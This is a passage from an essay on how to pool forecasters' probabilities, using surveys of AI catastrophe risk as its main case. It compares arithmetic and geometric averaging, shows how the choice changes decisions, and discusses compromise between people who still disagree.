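Each answer is 40 percentage points from the average, and Anna is below it on both steps while Ben is above it on both, so the covariance is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If Anna had instead said 10% for the first step and 90% for the second, and Ben the reverse, the covariance would be −0.16. Both would then put the risk at 9%, but pooling each step separately would still give 25%.

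Suppose either Anna or Ben is right about both steps, and we think each is equally likely to be right. The first step then has a 50% chance of happening. If it happens, Ben's chance of being right rises from 50% to 90%, because he thought it nine times as likely as Anna did. The chance of the second step is then 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%, and the chance of both is 50% × 82% = 41%. So we can pool arithmetically one step at a time and get the right answer if we update the weights as we go. We get 25% if we keep the weights equal, even though the second step only matters if Anna's forecast of the first did badly.

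Pooling the steps with fixed weights would be right if learning who was right about the first step told us nothing about who was right about the second. One reader of the essay doubted this for AI, because people who disagree about one step often have different models of the whole problem. The reader imagined one person who gives all six steps 10% and another who gives them all 99%. Their final probabilities are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Taking the arithmetic mean at each step and multiplying the six means gives only 2.6%.

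### Was independence the main fault?

Bates accepted that correlated answers were the essay's biggest limitation. He found more correlation in the survey than chance would produce, but mainly in answers about how hard alignment is. When he merged some of the steps that might be redundant, the geometric pool barely changed. He thought drawing the answers independently might have roughly halved the result, an error he considered tolerable on a question that nobody claims to answer to within a factor of ten.

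Jaime Sevilla, a researcher who usually recommends geometric pooling, thought the core problem was the assumption of independence and didn't consider the choice of average a major fault. He said so in a comment on the results of a later essay contest (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). He thought Bates should have taken each forecaster's total probability of catastrophe and pooled those totals geometrically. He defended geometric pooling mainly because it had a better record on resolved questions, and he saw no clear reason to treat AI risk differently.

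If a forecaster's total is the product of their six answers, Sevilla's correction raises the estimate only from 1.6% to 2.3%. Keeping the random draws but pooling them arithmetically raises it from 1.6% to 9.7%. The low headline figure is therefore due much more to the choice of average than to the independence assumption. Independence matters more under arithmetic pooling, where keeping each person's answers together raises the estimate from 9.7% to 17.3%.

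Sevilla's correction makes a much bigger difference if we use the totals people gave when asked directly. The geometric pool of those answers is 23.2%, ten times the 2.3% we get by multiplying each person's own steps. Both figures use the same rule to summarise roughly the same people's views of the same event, so the gap suggests that many respondents were inconsistent. Bates considered them consistent because 23.2% is close to 18.7%, but 18.7% is the product of group averages, so it can't show whether any individual was consistent.

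This fits another objection from readers, that the chain itself pushes estimates down. Respondents may forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened, or may avoid probabilities near 100% because they sound overconfident. Someone asked how likely AI is to be dangerous once it is powerful, badly aligned and widely deployed might still say 60% out of caution, and six such answers multiply to less than 5%. The chain also leaves out other routes to catastrophe, such as someone building a dangerous system out of curiosity despite weak incentives. Bates replied that he had found only one fully specified numerical model to use, and that people who saw many routes to catastrophe should publish their own models. That is a fair request, but the product of this chain is still an incomplete estimate.

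### Averaging over possible worlds

Bates often describes the simulated products as worlds we might live in, and concludes that we more likely than not live in one where the risk is below 3%. If they are worlds, the law of total probability requires an arithmetic average. An FTX Foundation employee, commenting in a personal capacity, illustrated this with coins. A fair coin toss determines which of two biased coins to toss next, one that lands heads 99% of the time or one that lands heads 1% of the time. The chance of heads on the second toss is 50%, but the geometric mean of the two probabilities is 9.9%.

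This version of the example doesn't work against Bates, who took the geometric mean of the odds. That also gives 50%, because 1% and 99% are equally far from 50%. But the commenter also gave a version without this symmetry. You win if two coins both land heads. One is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. If you played many times, with a new second coin each time, you would win about 25% of the games. The geometric pool is 9%, and anyone who bet according to it would turn down good bets.

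The simulation's results show the same problem. In Bates's published distribution, 7.6% of the simulated worlds have a risk above 35%. If these are worlds we might live in, they alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35%, or about 2.7%, to the total risk, and this contribution already exceeds 1.6%.

We can also divide the same risk into worlds in more than one way. The commenter described three arrangements of urns, each giving a 10% chance of drawing a dangerous ball if we pick an urn at random and then draw a ball from it. The arithmetic average is 10% in all three, but the geometric pool varies by a factor of about thirty.

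| Chance of each urn and its risk | Arithmetic | Geometric |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of 9.9% risk, 50% chance of 10.1% risk | 10% | 10% |
| 50% chance of 1% risk, 50% chance of 19% risk | 10% | 4.6% |
| 90% chance of 0.1% risk, 10% chance of 99.1% risk | 10% | 0.3% |

Bates replied that his data were closer to a set of forecasts than to a set of chances, and that the geometric pool is a reasonable default for forecasts. He held this view only weakly and accepted that there was a case for the arithmetic pool. The reply has some force, since the track record on resolved questions favours the geometric pool for ordinary forecasts. But it undermines the essay's other main claim, that there is a 50% chance that we live in a low-risk world. If the 5,000 products are forecasts, the half that fall below 3% show only how often a mixture of respondents' opinions gives a low number.

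### Does the distribution matter more than the average?

Bates's main defence was that the argument over averages missed the point of the essay, which was to look at the whole distribution. He compared relying on an average to a shop ordering trousers with 1.97 legs because some customers have fewer than two. In another of his examples, a house has a 50% chance of catching fire each year if a bad electrician wired it, and a 1% chance otherwise. An owner who knows only the average risk might buy expensive insurance, but it would be better to find out who did the wiring and then either replace it or stop worrying.

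This is a good argument for research into which kind of world we live in. Bates thought the most useful question was whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over, because the answers differed a lot between the low-risk and high-risk results. Self-described experts also differed most from everyone else on this question.

But we can't learn the distribution from the survey, because Bates asked for single probabilities. Suppose one person thinks our survival depends on a single fair coin toss in 2040. Another thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a 1% risk of catastrophe, or hard, with a 99% risk. Both would put the probability of catastrophe at 50%. Research could show the second person whether alignment is easy or hard, but the first can't learn the outcome until the coin lands. Some respondents complained that they had no way to describe a more complicated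 view.

The analogy with alien civilisations fails for a related reason. In Bates's illustration, borrowed from Scott Alexander, God tosses a coin and creates either ten billion alien civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but there is a 50% chance that we are alone, so the average is a poor guide to whether we should expect to see any aliens. Ted Sanders, another commenter on the contest results, found the method sensible for that problem because the expected number of civilisations and the chance of having none are different quantities. For AI, both the inputs and the result are probabilities of catastrophe. If God tosses a coin to decide whether the risk is 3% or 33%, the risk before we see the coin is 18%. Sanders became more sympathetic when he reread the essay and saw that Bates was using the geometric pool to combine survey answers.

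### How much the sample can support

The low headline figure depends on a few respondents. Ten of the 42 gave at least one step a probability below 10%, and one of them did so for four steps. In response to a reader's question, Bates removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, and the geometric pool rose from 1.6% to about 7%. There may be no good reason to discard the extreme answers, since a few sceptics could be right, but a figure this sensitive to them is a fragile summary of a community's opinion.

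Before pooling geometrically, Bates changed answers of exactly 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%, so a respondent who wrote 99.9% counted as more certain than one who wrote 100%. He also acknowledged that people had understood "alignment" in different ways and that he had no particular training in survey design.

The respondents weren't a random sample of experts either. Readers of these forums probably worry about AI more than most people do, which should make the estimate too high. Yet Bates said that almost everyone in his survey gave a probability of catastrophe above 1.6%. In Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk, the lowest of 44 answers was 1.9%. Describing 1.6% as what this community believes is therefore misleading. Bates replied that nearly everyone had also been wrong about aliens until Sandberg, Drexler and Ord corrected the statistics, but this supports his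 estimate only if the same correction is valid for AI.

### The contest and later chains

The Future Fund closed before it could judge the essay. Open Philanthropy (2023), a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, ran a smaller contest as the "spiritual successor" to the Future Fund's and awarded a total of $225,000 to six of the 135 entries. Bates's essay won one of the two $25,000 third prizes.

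The prize did not mean that the judges endorsed the 1.6% estimate. Schukraft wrote that they did not agree with every argument in the winning essays, and had sometimes rewarded a clear case for a conclusion they rejected. When asked, he said the winning essays had not changed the judges' minds very much as a group. Zach Stein-Perlman, a commenter who had read only part of "Dissolving AI Risk", called its method doomed and thought the headline figure should have been the arithmetic mean of 9.7%. The choice between the two figures would have determined whether the estimate fell below the Future Fund's 3% threshold.

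Bates expected the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project to produce better estimates, because it maps how the steps depend on one another and allows for several routes to catastrophe. He had also experimented with drawing from a distribution for each answer to handle the correlations, but thought the work needed a better statistician. A new survey could avoid much of the problem more simply by keeping each person's answers together and showing that person the product of their steps next to their direct estimate. Someone who had estimated 20% directly, but whose steps multiplied to 2%, could decide which number they believed before anyone pooled it with the rest.

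## Using a pooled probability to choose an action

The Future Fund cared about the probability of an AI catastrophe because it had grants to make. The expected loss from an event is its probability multiplied by the loss if it happens, so a probability five times as high makes the expected loss five times as high and justifies paying up to five times as much to remove a given share of the risk. When two small estimates differ by a factor of 100, the arithmetic pool is about five times the geometric pool. Two people who agree on every estimate and every cost could therefore differ fivefold over what prevention is worth because they pool the estimates differently.

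The philosopher Toby Ord gave an example of this in an online discussion of pooling in 2021. You can choose between 10 for certain and a gamble that pays 500 with probability p and otherwise pays nothing. The gamble is worth more than the certain 10 if p is above 10/500, or 2%. One expert puts p at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%. The arithmetic pool is 5.05%, so the gamble is worth 500 × 5.05%, or about 25, and is the better choice. The geometric pool is 1.04%, so the gamble is worth about 5 and the certain 10 is better.

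Ord thinks the arithmetic pool gives the better answer here. He lowers the second expert's estimate to one in a billion. The arithmetic pool hardly changes, but the geometric pool falls to about 0.001%, which would make a gamble for a prize of 500,000 worth only about 5. Yet if there is an even chance that the first expert is right, that gamble is worth at least 25,000. If the second expert's estimate is exactly zero, the geometric pool makes the gamble worthless however large the prize is.

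Jaime Sevilla thought the example depends on the unstated assumption that one expert is right and we don't know which. He agreed that the arithmetic pool is correct in that case. He still preferred the geometric pool for experts who have already weighed one another's arguments, but less confidently than before.

The geometric pool's better record on resolved questions doesn't settle which pool to use either, because a forecast can score almost as well as another and still lead to the wrong choice. If the right probability in Ord's example is 5.05%, forecasting 1.04% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0016, about a quarter of the gap between the two pools' scores on Metaculus. But the lower forecast would make you turn down a gamble with an expected value of 25 for a certain 10.

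### Two surveyors and one house

In another of Ord's examples, you have rented a house for the night and two surveyors have estimated the chance that it will collapse. One says 50% and the other says one in ten trillion. The arithmetic pool is 25% and the geometric pool is about one in three million.

Suppose a room elsewhere costs $200 and you value avoiding a collapse at $10 million. Moving is worth the money if the chance of collapse is above 1 in 50,000, so you would leave under the arithmetic pool and stay under the geometric pool. Ord thinks you clearly should leave. Staying would make sense only if you were more than 99.99% sure that the alarmed surveyor was wrong.

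One critic replied that neither surveyor's estimate is believable. A house with a 50% chance of collapsing each night has less than a 1% chance of lasting a week, and a house with the other surveyor's figure would almost certainly still be standing in 100 million years. The critic would ignore both surveyors and use the ordinary rate at which rented houses collapse. That is good advice about houses, but we have no such rate for AI catastrophe.

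Another critic thought that well-calibrated people would almost never disagree this much unless one of them had seen decisive evidence. If the second surveyor were willing to bet heavily at those odds, the critic would take the tiny estimate very seriously. Ord answered that scientists often report such numbers because they calculate 10⁻¹² from a model and give that as the probability, without allowing for mistakes in the model. If there is even a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is wrong, and the risk would then be 1%, the overall risk is at least 1 in 100,000.

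### When a tiny estimate carries information

The arithmetic pool has its own problem because the person with the highest estimate can almost determine the result. Sevilla imagines an outsider who gives an event a 10% chance and an insider with privileged information who gives it a very low one. We would want the pool to respond to how confident the insider is, but it depends almost entirely on the outsider's estimate.

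| Outsider | Insider | Arithmetic pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 5.05% | 1.04% |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 5.005% | 0.33% |

The insider's second estimate requires about ten times as much evidence as the first, but replacing the first with the second barely changes the arithmetic pool. Someone using that pool to set a prevention budget would choose nearly the same amount in both cases.

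Alex Mennen, who defends the arithmetic pool, objected that this example gives one expert better information and then treats the two equally. If we know who the insider is, we should give them more weight. With a weight of 90% for the insider, the arithmetic pool is 1.09% in the first case and 1.01% in the second. This mostly corrects the pool's level, but the pool still barely responds when the insider's probability falls. For the pool to fall much further, we would have to trust the insider more as they became more confident. That is reasonable if they are more confident because of something they have checked, but not if they are overconfident.

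The insider may also be the person with the high estimate. Suppose a senior official says there is a 90% chance that the government will adopt an unusual policy, and nine other people say 1%. The arithmetic pool is 9.9% and the geometric pool is about 2%. If the official is honest and well calibrated, both pooled figures are much too low.

### Mennen's argument for averaging probabilities

Mennen sets out the general case in *Average probabilities, not log odds* (2021). It starts with someone who knows nothing about a subject and has asked two experts, who give probabilities of 1% and 10%. The geometric pool is 3.2% and the arithmetic pool is 5.5%.

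Mennen's first argument is that geometric pools of related events may not add up properly. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. If we pool each event as a separate yes/no question, the geometric pool is 32.5% for each, which totals only about 97%. Suppose a bookmaker used these probabilities to price three tickets, each paying a dollar if its event happens. The bookmaker would collect about 97 cents for the set and always pay out a dollar.

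One commenter suggested rescaling the three pools to a third each. Mennen replied that the probability of A would then depend on whether anyone had also asked about B and C, the same problem as with the monster under the bed.

The second argument is that the arithmetic pool is correct if one expert is right and we don't know which, whereas Mennen could think of no situation that makes the geometric pool correct. (Mennen accepts that neither average is right when the experts have independent evidence.)

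The essay then answers the worry that averaging probabilities ignores tiny estimates, in three steps:

1. A tiny probability need not reflect strong evidence. Suppose two experts forecast the exact sequence of 20 coin flips. One gives every sequence the same chance, about one in a million. The other gives one particular sequence 10%. The second expert is the one claiming to know something special about the coin, although the first gave that sequence a far more extreme probability.
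2. An unreliable person can do only limited damage to the arithmetic pool of a large group, but can move the geometric pool as far as they like.
3. Expected costs and benefits depend on probabilities. If one expert says 1% or 3% and the other says 0.01% or one in a billion, the first expert's answer matters more to the decision. Moving from 1% to 3% adds a whole percentage point to the arithmetic pool, while the second expert's change subtracts only 0.005 points.

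We can't tell from the probability alone whether a superforecaster who gives extinction by 2030 a one-in-a-million chance has strong evidence that it won't happen or simply starts from the view that extinction is extremely rare.

Mennen also considers a single person deciding what odds to accept. You might bet on an event at odds that imply 1%, bet against it at odds that imply 10%, and refuse to bet in between. One reason to refuse is that someone's willingness to take the other side is evidence that they know something you don't. If that is your reason, 1% and 10% are the probabilities you might adopt after learning what they know. To be rational, your current probability must equal the average of the probabilities you might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. If 1% and 10% are equally likely, your current probability is 5.5%.

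This argument is sound for the case it describes, but it applies to pooling only if the experts' estimates are like the views we might hold after learning which of them is right. Someone who thinks both experts are making random errors expects instead to settle on an estimate between theirs.

### Answers to Mennen

One reader offered a counterexample in the comments on the essay. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth person says 1 in 10. The arithmetic pool is about 1 in 100, so a $2 ticket for a $1 million prize appears to be worth $10,000. The geometric pool is about 1 in 20 million, which makes the ticket worth 5 cents.

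Another reader replied with a case that has the same numbers but the opposite answer. Ten people estimate the chance that you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine work from the length of the sequence and the size of a typical virus, and get 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks up the sequence, finds that it occurs in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says 1 in 10. Here we should listen to the tenth person. No rule that uses only the ten numbers can lead to good choices in both cases.

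A third commenter built a simulation to show that geometric pooling, which averages log-odds, can work better than arithmetic pooling. The simulated experts watch the same evidence arrive but stop watching at different times, and nobody knows who watched longest. The probability starts at 50%, and each expert honestly reports what it was when they stopped. Reports further from 50% tend to come from experts who saw more evidence, so they deserve more influence. Geometric pooling gives them more, and it did better than arithmetic pooling across a wide range of settings. Mennen at first thought the simulated experts were overconfident but later accepted that they weren't.

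The starting probability matters here too. If everyone starts at 1%, a person who reports 50% has moved much further than one who reports 0.5%, and has probably seen more evidence. But the geometric pool still gives the lower report more influence than the arithmetic pool would. A simulation in which everyone starts at 50% is therefore little help in deciding how to pool forecasts of extinction.

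Someone else suggested averaging probabilities for bets and log-odds for forecasts that will be scored. Mennen answered that under a proper scoring rule, people get the best expected score by reporting the probability at which they would be indifferent between betting for and against. That is correct, so anyone who uses one number to forecast and another to bet needs a better reason than the change of purpose.

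The hardest exchange to resolve began when a commenter supposed that each forecaster's log-odds are the correct value plus random noise. Mennen pointed out that even a single forecast then needs adjusting. For example, if someone reports 1%, and all you know is that their odds are equally likely to be ten times too high or too low, the correct probability is either 0.1% or 9.2%. The probability to use for a bet is the average, 4.6%. The commenter conceded this but noted that with many such forecasters the errors cancel, so the geometric pool, unlike the arithmetic pool, approaches the correct probability.

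Both points seem right, and together they suggest averaging the log-odds first, to cancel the errors, and then taking the arithmetic average over the remaining uncertainty. The FTX Foundation employee who criticised Bates's simulation recommended this order for deciding which bets to take. If the geometric pool is 1%, but its odds could still be three times too high or too low, the probability to use in a decision is about 1.6%.

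Sevilla also recommends the arithmetic pool in some cases. In *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* (2021), he kept the geometric pool as the default but recommended averaging probabilities across models with mutually exclusive assumptions. He suggested removing badly calibrated outliers or using the median. A reader then asked him how to combine estimates of extinction risk that came from fitting different statistical distributions to the same data and spanned many orders of magnitude. Sevilla preferred the arithmetic mean, because most of the risk came from the possibility that one of the more alarming distributions was right, and the priority was to rule that out. The reader still preferred the median. Those estimates came from models rather than people, but they differed widely, as forecasts of AI catastrophe do.

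### A policy with invented costs

Suppose governments are considering safety rules that would cut the probability of extinction from AI by a tenth, for example from 2% to 1.8%. If we value the loss at $1 million for each of 8 billion people and leave out future generations, extinction would be a loss of $8,000 trillion. The rules are then worth a tenth of that multiplied by p, or $800 trillion × p, where p is the probability of extinction without them. These figures are invented, but they show where the choice of pool changes the decision.

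| Estimates | Value under the arithmetic pool | Value under the geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| XPT medians for 2030: 0.02% and 0.0001% | $80 billion | $11 billion |
| XPT medians for 2100: 3% and 0.38% | $13.5 trillion | $8.6 trillion |
| Hypothetical pair: 90% and 1% | $364 trillion | $185 trillion |

If the programme costs $10 trillion, it is worthwhile when the probability of extinction is above 10/800, or 1.25%. For the 2100 medians, the arithmetic pool is 1.69% and the geometric pool is 1.07%, so governments should adopt the programme only if they use the arithmetic pool.

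At many other prices, the choice of rule makes no difference. Below $3 trillion, the programme is worthwhile even on the superforecasters' estimate, and above $24 trillion, it isn't worthwhile even on the experts'. Between those prices the two groups would disagree, but the two pools lead to different actions only between $8.6 trillion and $13.5 trillion. It therefore makes sense to work out the threshold before arguing about how to pool.

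Other assumptions can matter more than the choice of pool. If the programme removes a twentieth of the risk instead of a tenth, it isn't worth $10 trillion under either pool. If it still removes a tenth but we double the value of a life, it is worth $10 trillion under both. The two averages of the XPT's 2100 medians differ by a factor of 1.6, so a government would probably learn more by studying how well the programme works than by choosing between them.

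The choice of rule matters far more when one person disagrees with everyone else. If nine advisers say 0.0001% and a tenth says 90%, the programme is worth $72 trillion under the arithmetic pool and $4 billion under the geometric pool. It is hard to defend spending up to $72 trillion because of one adviser, as the arithmetic pool would allow, or letting any one of the other nine reduce the programme's value to nothing by giving a probability of zero, as the geometric pool would. A government should find out why the tenth adviser is so worried before it uses either number.

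Caution does not seem to be a good reason for a government to choose the arithmetic pool, even though it is usually higher for small risks. Sevilla thinks that if we want to treat a probability as higher for the sake of caution, we should do so however we arrived at it. It would be clearer to include the caution in the estimate of a catastrophe's harm, for example by counting the loss of future generations. This lowers the threshold for action without requiring anyone to change what they believe about the risk.

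### Deciding from the whole spread

A single pooled probability doesn't show how much we could gain by learning more. Suppose that either the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38% is right, with equal probability. The $10 trillion programme then has a net benefit of $14 trillion if the experts are right and a net cost of $7 trillion if the superforecasters are, so adopting it now has an expected net benefit of $3.5 trillion. If governments could first find out which group was right, they would adopt the programme only if the experts were, for an expected net benefit of $7 trillion. Finding out would therefore be worth up to $3.5 trillion to them.

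If both groups had said 1.69%, the arithmetic pool would be the same, but there would be no disagreement to resolve. No study could settle the disagreement cleanly, and four months of debate in the XPT barely changed either group's forecasts. Waiting for an answer could also be dangerous if the experts are right.

Another participant in the 2021 discussion used a smaller example. Three equally trusted sources put the chance that a particular problem will close an organisation within ten years at 10%, 0.1% and 0.001%. It seems careless not to investigate the problem when one source in three says 10%, but someone using the geometric pool, which is about 0.1%, might decide not to. The arithmetic pool of 3.4% would at least give them a reason to ask that source why its estimate is so high.

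The spread also matters when a decision depends on how long something lasts. In an example from Ord, two experts put an institution's annual chance of failing at 10% and 0.1%. Pooling the annual probabilities first gives an expected lifespan of about 20 years with the arithmetic pool and about 100 years with the geometric pool. But if one expert is right and we don't know which, the expected lifespan is the average of 10 years and 1,000 years, or 505 years.

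Pooling the estimates first is a mistake because it treats the annual risk as fixed, even though each year without a failure is evidence for the lower estimate. The chance of failure in the first year is 5.05%. If the institution survives ten years, the chance of failure in the next year is 2.7%, and if it survives fifty years, the chance is 0.15%.

The same mistake can greatly distort a long-range forecast of AI catastrophe. If two estimates of the annual risk are 10% and 0.1%, using their arithmetic average of 5.05% every year implies a 98% chance of catastrophe within 75 years. Calculating the 75-year risk from each estimate and then averaging the results gives 54%. The arithmetic pool is correct for next year in this example, but repeating it every year greatly overstates the risk over the rest of the century.

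Ord concludes that an ideal decision-maker would keep the whole distribution of estimates and use it to calculate the expected value of each action. Sevilla partly disagrees. He thinks we should combine the forecasts into one best guess about the event, regardless of how we plan to use it, and keep the spread to judge how much new information might change that guess. The two views are compatible if the best guess covers everything the decision depends on. In the institution example, that means a probability for each possible year of failure rather than a single annual percentage.

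Sevilla recommends that people publishing forecasts report the number of forecasters and the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of their estimates alongside the pooled probability. Readers could then see whether their threshold for action falls within the range of disagreement. A reader with a threshold of 1.25% would want to know whether a pooled probability of 1.7% came from ten people who all said about 1.7%, or from nine who said almost zero and one who said 17%.

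## Pooling as a compromise between people who still disagree

The directors of a foundation may have to choose one policy on AI when they give very different probabilities of catastrophe. Even if each director is confident that their own estimate is the best available, they could agree to act on a pooled number for reasons that have little to do with accuracy.

People who still disagree may compromise because they need to make a single decision. An AI company, for example, must either release a model or hold it back, even if its employees disagree about the danger. People may also think a colleague's judgement deserves some influence simply because the colleague belongs to the group, much as a voter accepts the result of an election without concluding that the majority was right. And people who expect to work together for years may give way on one decision so that others will give way on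 the next.

Acting alone can also be dangerous. Suppose ten companies each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe. If any of them can release it, the chance that at least one will is about 65%. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, thinks everyone should defer to the group when one person can undo the restraint of all the others.

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, distinguish a consensus, in which everyone adopts the group's probability as their own, from a compromise, in which each person keeps their private estimate and uses the group's probability only when representing the group or acting for it.

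### Two doctors and two diagnoses

Both sides of a disagreement can gain from a compromise without either changing their mind. In LessWrong's *Epistemic Prisoner's Dilemma*, a village's two doctors disagree about which disease is causing an epidemic there. The first is more than 99% sure that it is malaria, and the second is equally sure that it is bird flu. An authority they both trust takes them to separate rooms and offers each a choice. The first doctor can have 5,000 units of malaria medicine or 10,000 of bird flu medicine. The second can have 5,000 units of bird flu medicine or 10,000 of malaria medicine.

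| | Second doctor takes bird flu medicine | Second doctor takes malaria medicine |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor takes malaria medicine | 5,000 for malaria, 5,000 for bird flu | 15,000 for malaria, none for bird flu |
| First doctor takes bird flu medicine | None for malaria, 15,000 for bird flu | 10,000 for malaria, 10,000 for bird flu |

Suppose the first doctor is 99% sure of malaria. If the second doctor takes bird flu medicine, the first expects 5,000 useful units from choosing malaria medicine and only 150 from choosing bird flu medicine. If the second takes malaria medicine, the first expects 14,850 useful units from choosing malaria medicine and 10,000 from choosing bird flu medicine. The first doctor should therefore choose malaria medicine either way. By the same reasoning, the second should choose bird flu medicine, so the village ends up with 5,000 useful units.

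If each had taken the medicine they considered useless, the village would have had 10,000 useful units whichever diagnosis was right. Each doctor, judging by their own diagnosis, prefers that result. But each can do even better by breaking the agreement, so they need some reason to trust each other. Tomasik points out that people who face such choices repeatedly have a strong reason to cooperate, because each can respond to a betrayal in the next round.

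Acting on a pooled probability would also get the doctors to cooperate, even though neither believes it. Both the arithmetic and the geometric pool of 99% and 1% are 50%, and a doctor acting on 50% would choose 10,000 units of either medicine over 5,000 of the other.

The two averages can differ if the doctors are not equally confident. If the second doctor gives malaria a 10% chance, the arithmetic pool is 54.5% and the geometric pool is 76.8%. With these quantities, the first doctor should take malaria medicine only if the probability of malaria is above two-thirds. Under the arithmetic pool, the village therefore still gets 10,000 units of each medicine. Under the geometric pool, both doctors take malaria medicine, so the village gets 15,000 units of it and nothing for bird flu. The second doctor would expect only 1,500 of those units to be useful, compared with 5,000 useful units without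 a deal.

With equal weights, the arithmetic pool always produces the good outcome in this game, because the doctors face a dilemma only if one puts malaria above two-thirds and the other puts it below one-third, and the average of two such numbers must lie between one-third and two-thirds. But this result depends on the quantities of medicine. If the larger packs held 6,000 units and the doctors gave malaria 99% and 20%, the arithmetic pool of 59.5% would also lead both to choose malaria medicine, and the second doctor would again be worse off by their own probabilities.

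### Exchanging risk models

The researcher Linch Zhang proposed a similar arrangement during the COVID-19 pandemic and called it epistemic trade. In Zhang's example, Alice thinks the virus spreads mainly through the air, so masks matter and washing hands is pointless. Bob thinks it spreads mainly on surfaces and believes the opposite. They respect each other's judgement equally, and discussion hasn't changed either's mind. Alice finds masks so unpleasant that she wears one in only about 70% of the situations she considers dangerous, but she finds washing her hands easy. The reverse is true for Bob. Zhang suggests that each act as if the other were right.

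Whether this is a gain depends on what Alice and Bob care about. In Zhang's version, they live far apart and each cares only about their own health. If each precaution works in proportion to how often they take it, Alice's private model implies that she would exchange 70% protection for none. She benefits only if she takes Bob's model seriously. If she gives each model a 50% chance, masks offer her 35% protection on average and washing offers 50%. But then, as one reader roughly pointed out, she should switch regardless of what Bob does, so there is no trade.

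Zhang tentatively answered that people free to adopt any respected colleague's model would all choose the most convenient one. A partner who accepts the inconvenient half of the exchange gives some assurance that this isn't happening. Zhang gave the core idea only about a 60% chance of being true.

The exchange works much better if Alice and Bob care about each other's health as much as their own. Alice believes that she starts with 70% protection and Bob with none. After the exchange, Bob wears a mask all the time, so in her view he has full protection and she has none. Their combined protection rises from 0.7 to 1. Bob calculates the same gain with the roles reversed, so both think the exchange has made them safer as a pair, and neither has had to doubt their own model.

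Another reader suggested using the name for any deal that both sides prefer because they have different beliefs, and gave lobbying on AI as an example. People who expect rapid and dangerous progress could ask for strict rules that apply only if it happens, and concede more to other lobbyists if it doesn't.

Suppose one group gives rapid progress a 50% chance and another gives it 5%. The second group accepts strict rules that apply only if progress is rapid, in which case the first group would gain 100 and the second would lose 100. In return, the first group drops a proposal for the slow case, so if progress is slow, the first group would lose 20 and the second would gain 20.

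| | First group expects | Second group expects |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules if progress is rapid | +50 | −5 |
| No extra rules if progress is slow | −10 | +19 |
| Total | +40 | +14 |

Pooling first would prevent this deal. If both groups acted on the arithmetic pool of 27.5%, the package would be worth +13 to the first group and −13 to the second, so the second would refuse it. People who want to compromise should therefore look for such deals before agreeing on a single probability.

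### If everyone wants the same thing

Sometimes the parties share their values and disagree only about the probability. Suppose a policy leads to an outcome worth u if there is a catastrophe and v if there isn't, and everyone agrees on u and v. The two people give catastrophe probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the group chooses the policy with the highest weighted sum of their expected values:

w₁[p₁u + (1 − p₁)v] + w₂[p₂u + (1 − p₂)v] = Pu + (1 − P)v, where P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂

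P is the arithmetic pool, so the group acts exactly like one person whose probability is P, even if no member believes that number. The same holds for any number of people and outcomes.

For example, the imaginary $10 trillion safety programme had a net benefit on the XPT experts' estimate and a net cost on the superforecasters'. Averaging these two values gives a net benefit of $3.5 trillion, which is also the programme's value under the arithmetic pool.

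A weighted sum never selects a policy if everyone prefers the same alternative, because that alternative would have a higher sum. But it can select a policy that some members consider harmful, as the superforecasters would consider the programme. Those members might accept this as part of a longer agreement in which they sometimes get the policy they prefer, or prefer to negotiate over each decision.

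The weights in this sum could be equal because everyone has an equal vote, or they could reflect each side's bargaining power, rather than the probability that each side is right. Tomasik expects power to determine them. In his example, two movements with opposed values each have a 50% chance of winning total control of the future. Each values that control at 100, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. A settlement that protects what each cares about most might be worth 60 to both. If one side were more likely to win, it would demand more in the settlement.

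If the group sticks to the sum it agreed on at the start, each person's influence changes as events test their forecasts. After an event happens, each person's share of the sum is proportional to their original weight times the probability they gave that event. The XPT's experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Starting from equal weights, the experts' weight would have risen to 79% after AI reached that standard. If neither group had changed its forecast of extinction by 2100, the arithmetic pool would have risen from 1.69% to about 2.4%. A single question can mislead, and the groups were about equally accurate over all 38 resolved questions.

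Both sides have a reason to accept such a rule in advance, because each expects its own forecasts to do better. On the Olympiad question, each group would have expected to end up with slightly more than half the weight. The rule also protects the group from the kind of sure loss Acme suffered by keeping its weights fixed.

### Multiplying gains instead of probabilities

Nash bargaining is another standard way to model a compromise. It chooses the option that maximises the product of the parties' gains, measured against what each would have without a deal. The geometric pool also uses a product, but of the parties' probabilities rather than their gains.

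Suppose two directors have $100 million to divide between AI safety and malaria nets. Both think that a dollar for AI safety does 20 times p as much good as a dollar for nets, where p is the probability of catastrophe. One puts p at 90%, so safety is 18 times as valuable as nets. The other puts it at 1%, so safety is only a fifth as valuable. If the share for AI safety is x and the money goes unspent without a deal, Nash bargaining maximises

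(18x + 1 − x) × (0.2x + 1 − x)

The best x is about 0.6.

| Rule | AI safety | Malaria nets |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic pool, 45.5% | $100 million | Nothing |
| Geometric pool, 23.2% | $100 million | Nothing |
| Nash bargaining, if no deal means no spending | $60 million | $40 million |
| Nash bargaining, if no deal means each director spends half | $50 million | $50 million |

Both pools are above 5%, the probability at which safety becomes the better use of the money, so all of it goes to safety under either one. The sceptical director gets nothing they wanted, even though the geometric pool is a long way towards their estimate. Nash bargaining gives them $40 million or $50 million, depending on what would happen without a deal, which has no effect on either pool.

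### Does protecting minorities favour the geometric pool?

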